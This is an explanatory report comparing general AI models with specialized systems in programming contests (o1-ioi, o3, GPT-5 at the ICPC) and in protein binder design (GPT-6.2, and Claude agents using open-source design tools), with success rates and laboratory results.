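Programming contests allowed a fairly direct comparison, because OpenAI entered both a specialized system and a more general successor. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the specialized system, o1-ioi, which OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high-school students. OpenAI took o1, a general reasoning model, trained it further on programming problems, and added a strategy that people had designed for the contest.

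The contest divides each problem into subtasks. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote generators that produced 256 random test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of these inputs. It then ranked the groups, partly by how their programs did on the tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The later model o3 had no such strategy. It received far more reinforcement learning, and for the IOI problems the researchers submitted the 50 of its 1,024 attempts that had used the most computation. The table gives ratings from simulated contests on the website CodeForces.

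| System | Rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% of competitors |
| o1-ioi, additional training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The hand-built selection methods added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, about three times as many as the additional training did. But o3 was rated another 510 points higher, which by the usual rating formula means it would beat the full o1-ioi system in about 95% of contests.

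The IOI results were similar. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. When OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same submission limit, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had also learned some of the hand-built strategy by itself. On problems where answers were hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared the results with those of its faster solution.

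The comparison doesn't show that o3 did better only because it was more general, since it also had much more training than o1-ioi. o3 was also already skilled at programming, and its weights now held some of the specific knowledge that people had built into o1-ioi's contest strategy.

Special strategies remained useful for weaker models. In October 2025, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues combined gpt-oss-120b, an open general model, with a similar method of grouping, ranking and submitting programs (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*). This was the first time an open model had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems.

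By then, leading general models no longer needed such help. In September 2025, OpenAI entered GPT-5 and an experimental model in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the top contest for university teams. It had trained neither specifically for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Together they solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. The best human team solved 11, according to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025). Rohaninejad added that the models chose their own submissions without a special harness and got 11 problems right on the first try.

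### Protein design

A general model has less of an advantage in protein design, where specialized models have learned from large collections of measured protein structures. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so biologists often want a *binder*, a new protein that sticks to a chosen target. The designer has to find a suitable shape and then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. RFdiffusion, a widely used specialized program, generates the shapes.

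OpenAI built a specialized protein model, GPT-4b micro, described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. Then, in November 2026, it reported that its general GPT-6 models could design both protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

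For these tests, GPT-6.2 received the targets' structures and designed small binders. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives 18 binders for IL-17A, more than half of the total, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA.

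Specialized models still supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which designs to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The success rate was also below the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper, though the comparison is rough because the tests and laboratories differed. In a second experiment, the general models redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to grip their target, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. This task was easier because the antibodies already worked.

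On computational benchmarks, the best general model has overtaken some specialized ones. In one test, models design a new protein around a fixed fragment. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But the general models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which specialized programs do well. Some benchmark answers may also have been in the general models' training data.

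### A general agent with specialized tools

A general AI agent can design proteins by operating specialized programs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview received a list of targets, a computing budget and a prompt of about 16,000 words, but no preinstalled design programs. In sessions of 24 to 48 hours, the agents researched each target, chose where on its surface to attach a binder, installed and ran open-source programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

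Two outside laboratories tested every design exactly as delivered. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and the agents produced at least one design that bound for 14 of the 15 targets. For RBX1, a protein used in an open competition, 28 of the agents' 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in the competition. But none of their 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound, and the programs' scores had been little help in predicting this.

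Four of the targets also appeared in OpenAI's test. For these four, at least 153 of the Claude agents' 360 designs bound to their target. GPT-6.2 had 17 successes on the same four, out of roughly 260 designs if OpenAI divided its 322 evenly among its five targets. The two companies used different laboratories, models and budgets, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the specialized tools contributed. But it is large enough that a company that only wanted binders would have good reason to use those tools.

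It is harder to say whether the expertise in Anthropic's system came from Claude or from the specialized programs it used. The programs generated the designs' shapes and nearly all their sequences, and provided most of the basis for judging which designs would bind. Claude's ranking of its designs closely followed the programs' confidence scores and predicted binding about as well as those scores did, but no better.

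The prompt held much of the remaining knowledge. About a third of the prompt was scientific guidance, including the names of suitable programs and the criteria for choosing designs. The rest covered how the agents should manage their time and budget, delegate work and check results, and Anthropic had revised those instructions over several trial runs. A person who followed the same document might also look like an expert. Anthropic did not run a matching trial with human experts, so nobody knows how their results would have compared.

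The agents researched each target, chose where the binder should attach, and ran and repaired software for a day or two without human help. The choice of agent made little difference. When each model handled all the targets in one session, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's did, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Other tests suggest that a capable agent contributes something beyond its tools. *BioDesignBench*, from the Romero Lab at Duke University, gives agents 76 protein-design tasks and 17 tools, and compares them with a pipeline that uses tools in a fixed order. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 beat the pipeline. Unlike a fixed pipeline, an agent can change its plan when a result looks wrong.

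Specialized programs may be enough for routine work. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), general models using Rosetta, an established protein-modeling program, produced designs about as good as those of two specialized models, ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen. The specialized models cost almost nothing to run by comparison. A laboratory that needed a million similar designs would have little reason to pay for an agent to work on each one.

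An agent can also write its own tools, as Claude Fable 5 did when it built and repaired a chess program. Much of the skill was then in the program, and a weaker model might have played well by running it. But the general model had developed the program through practice, so the model's learning explains how quickly the skill appeared.

The protein tools rely on measured structures that biologists have deposited in a shared database since 1971. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of them. Claude's agents could work at a professional standard within two days because people had spent half a century collecting that data and several years turning it into programs. In a field without such a collection, a general agent would find no comparable tool to install and would have to gather the data before it could build one.
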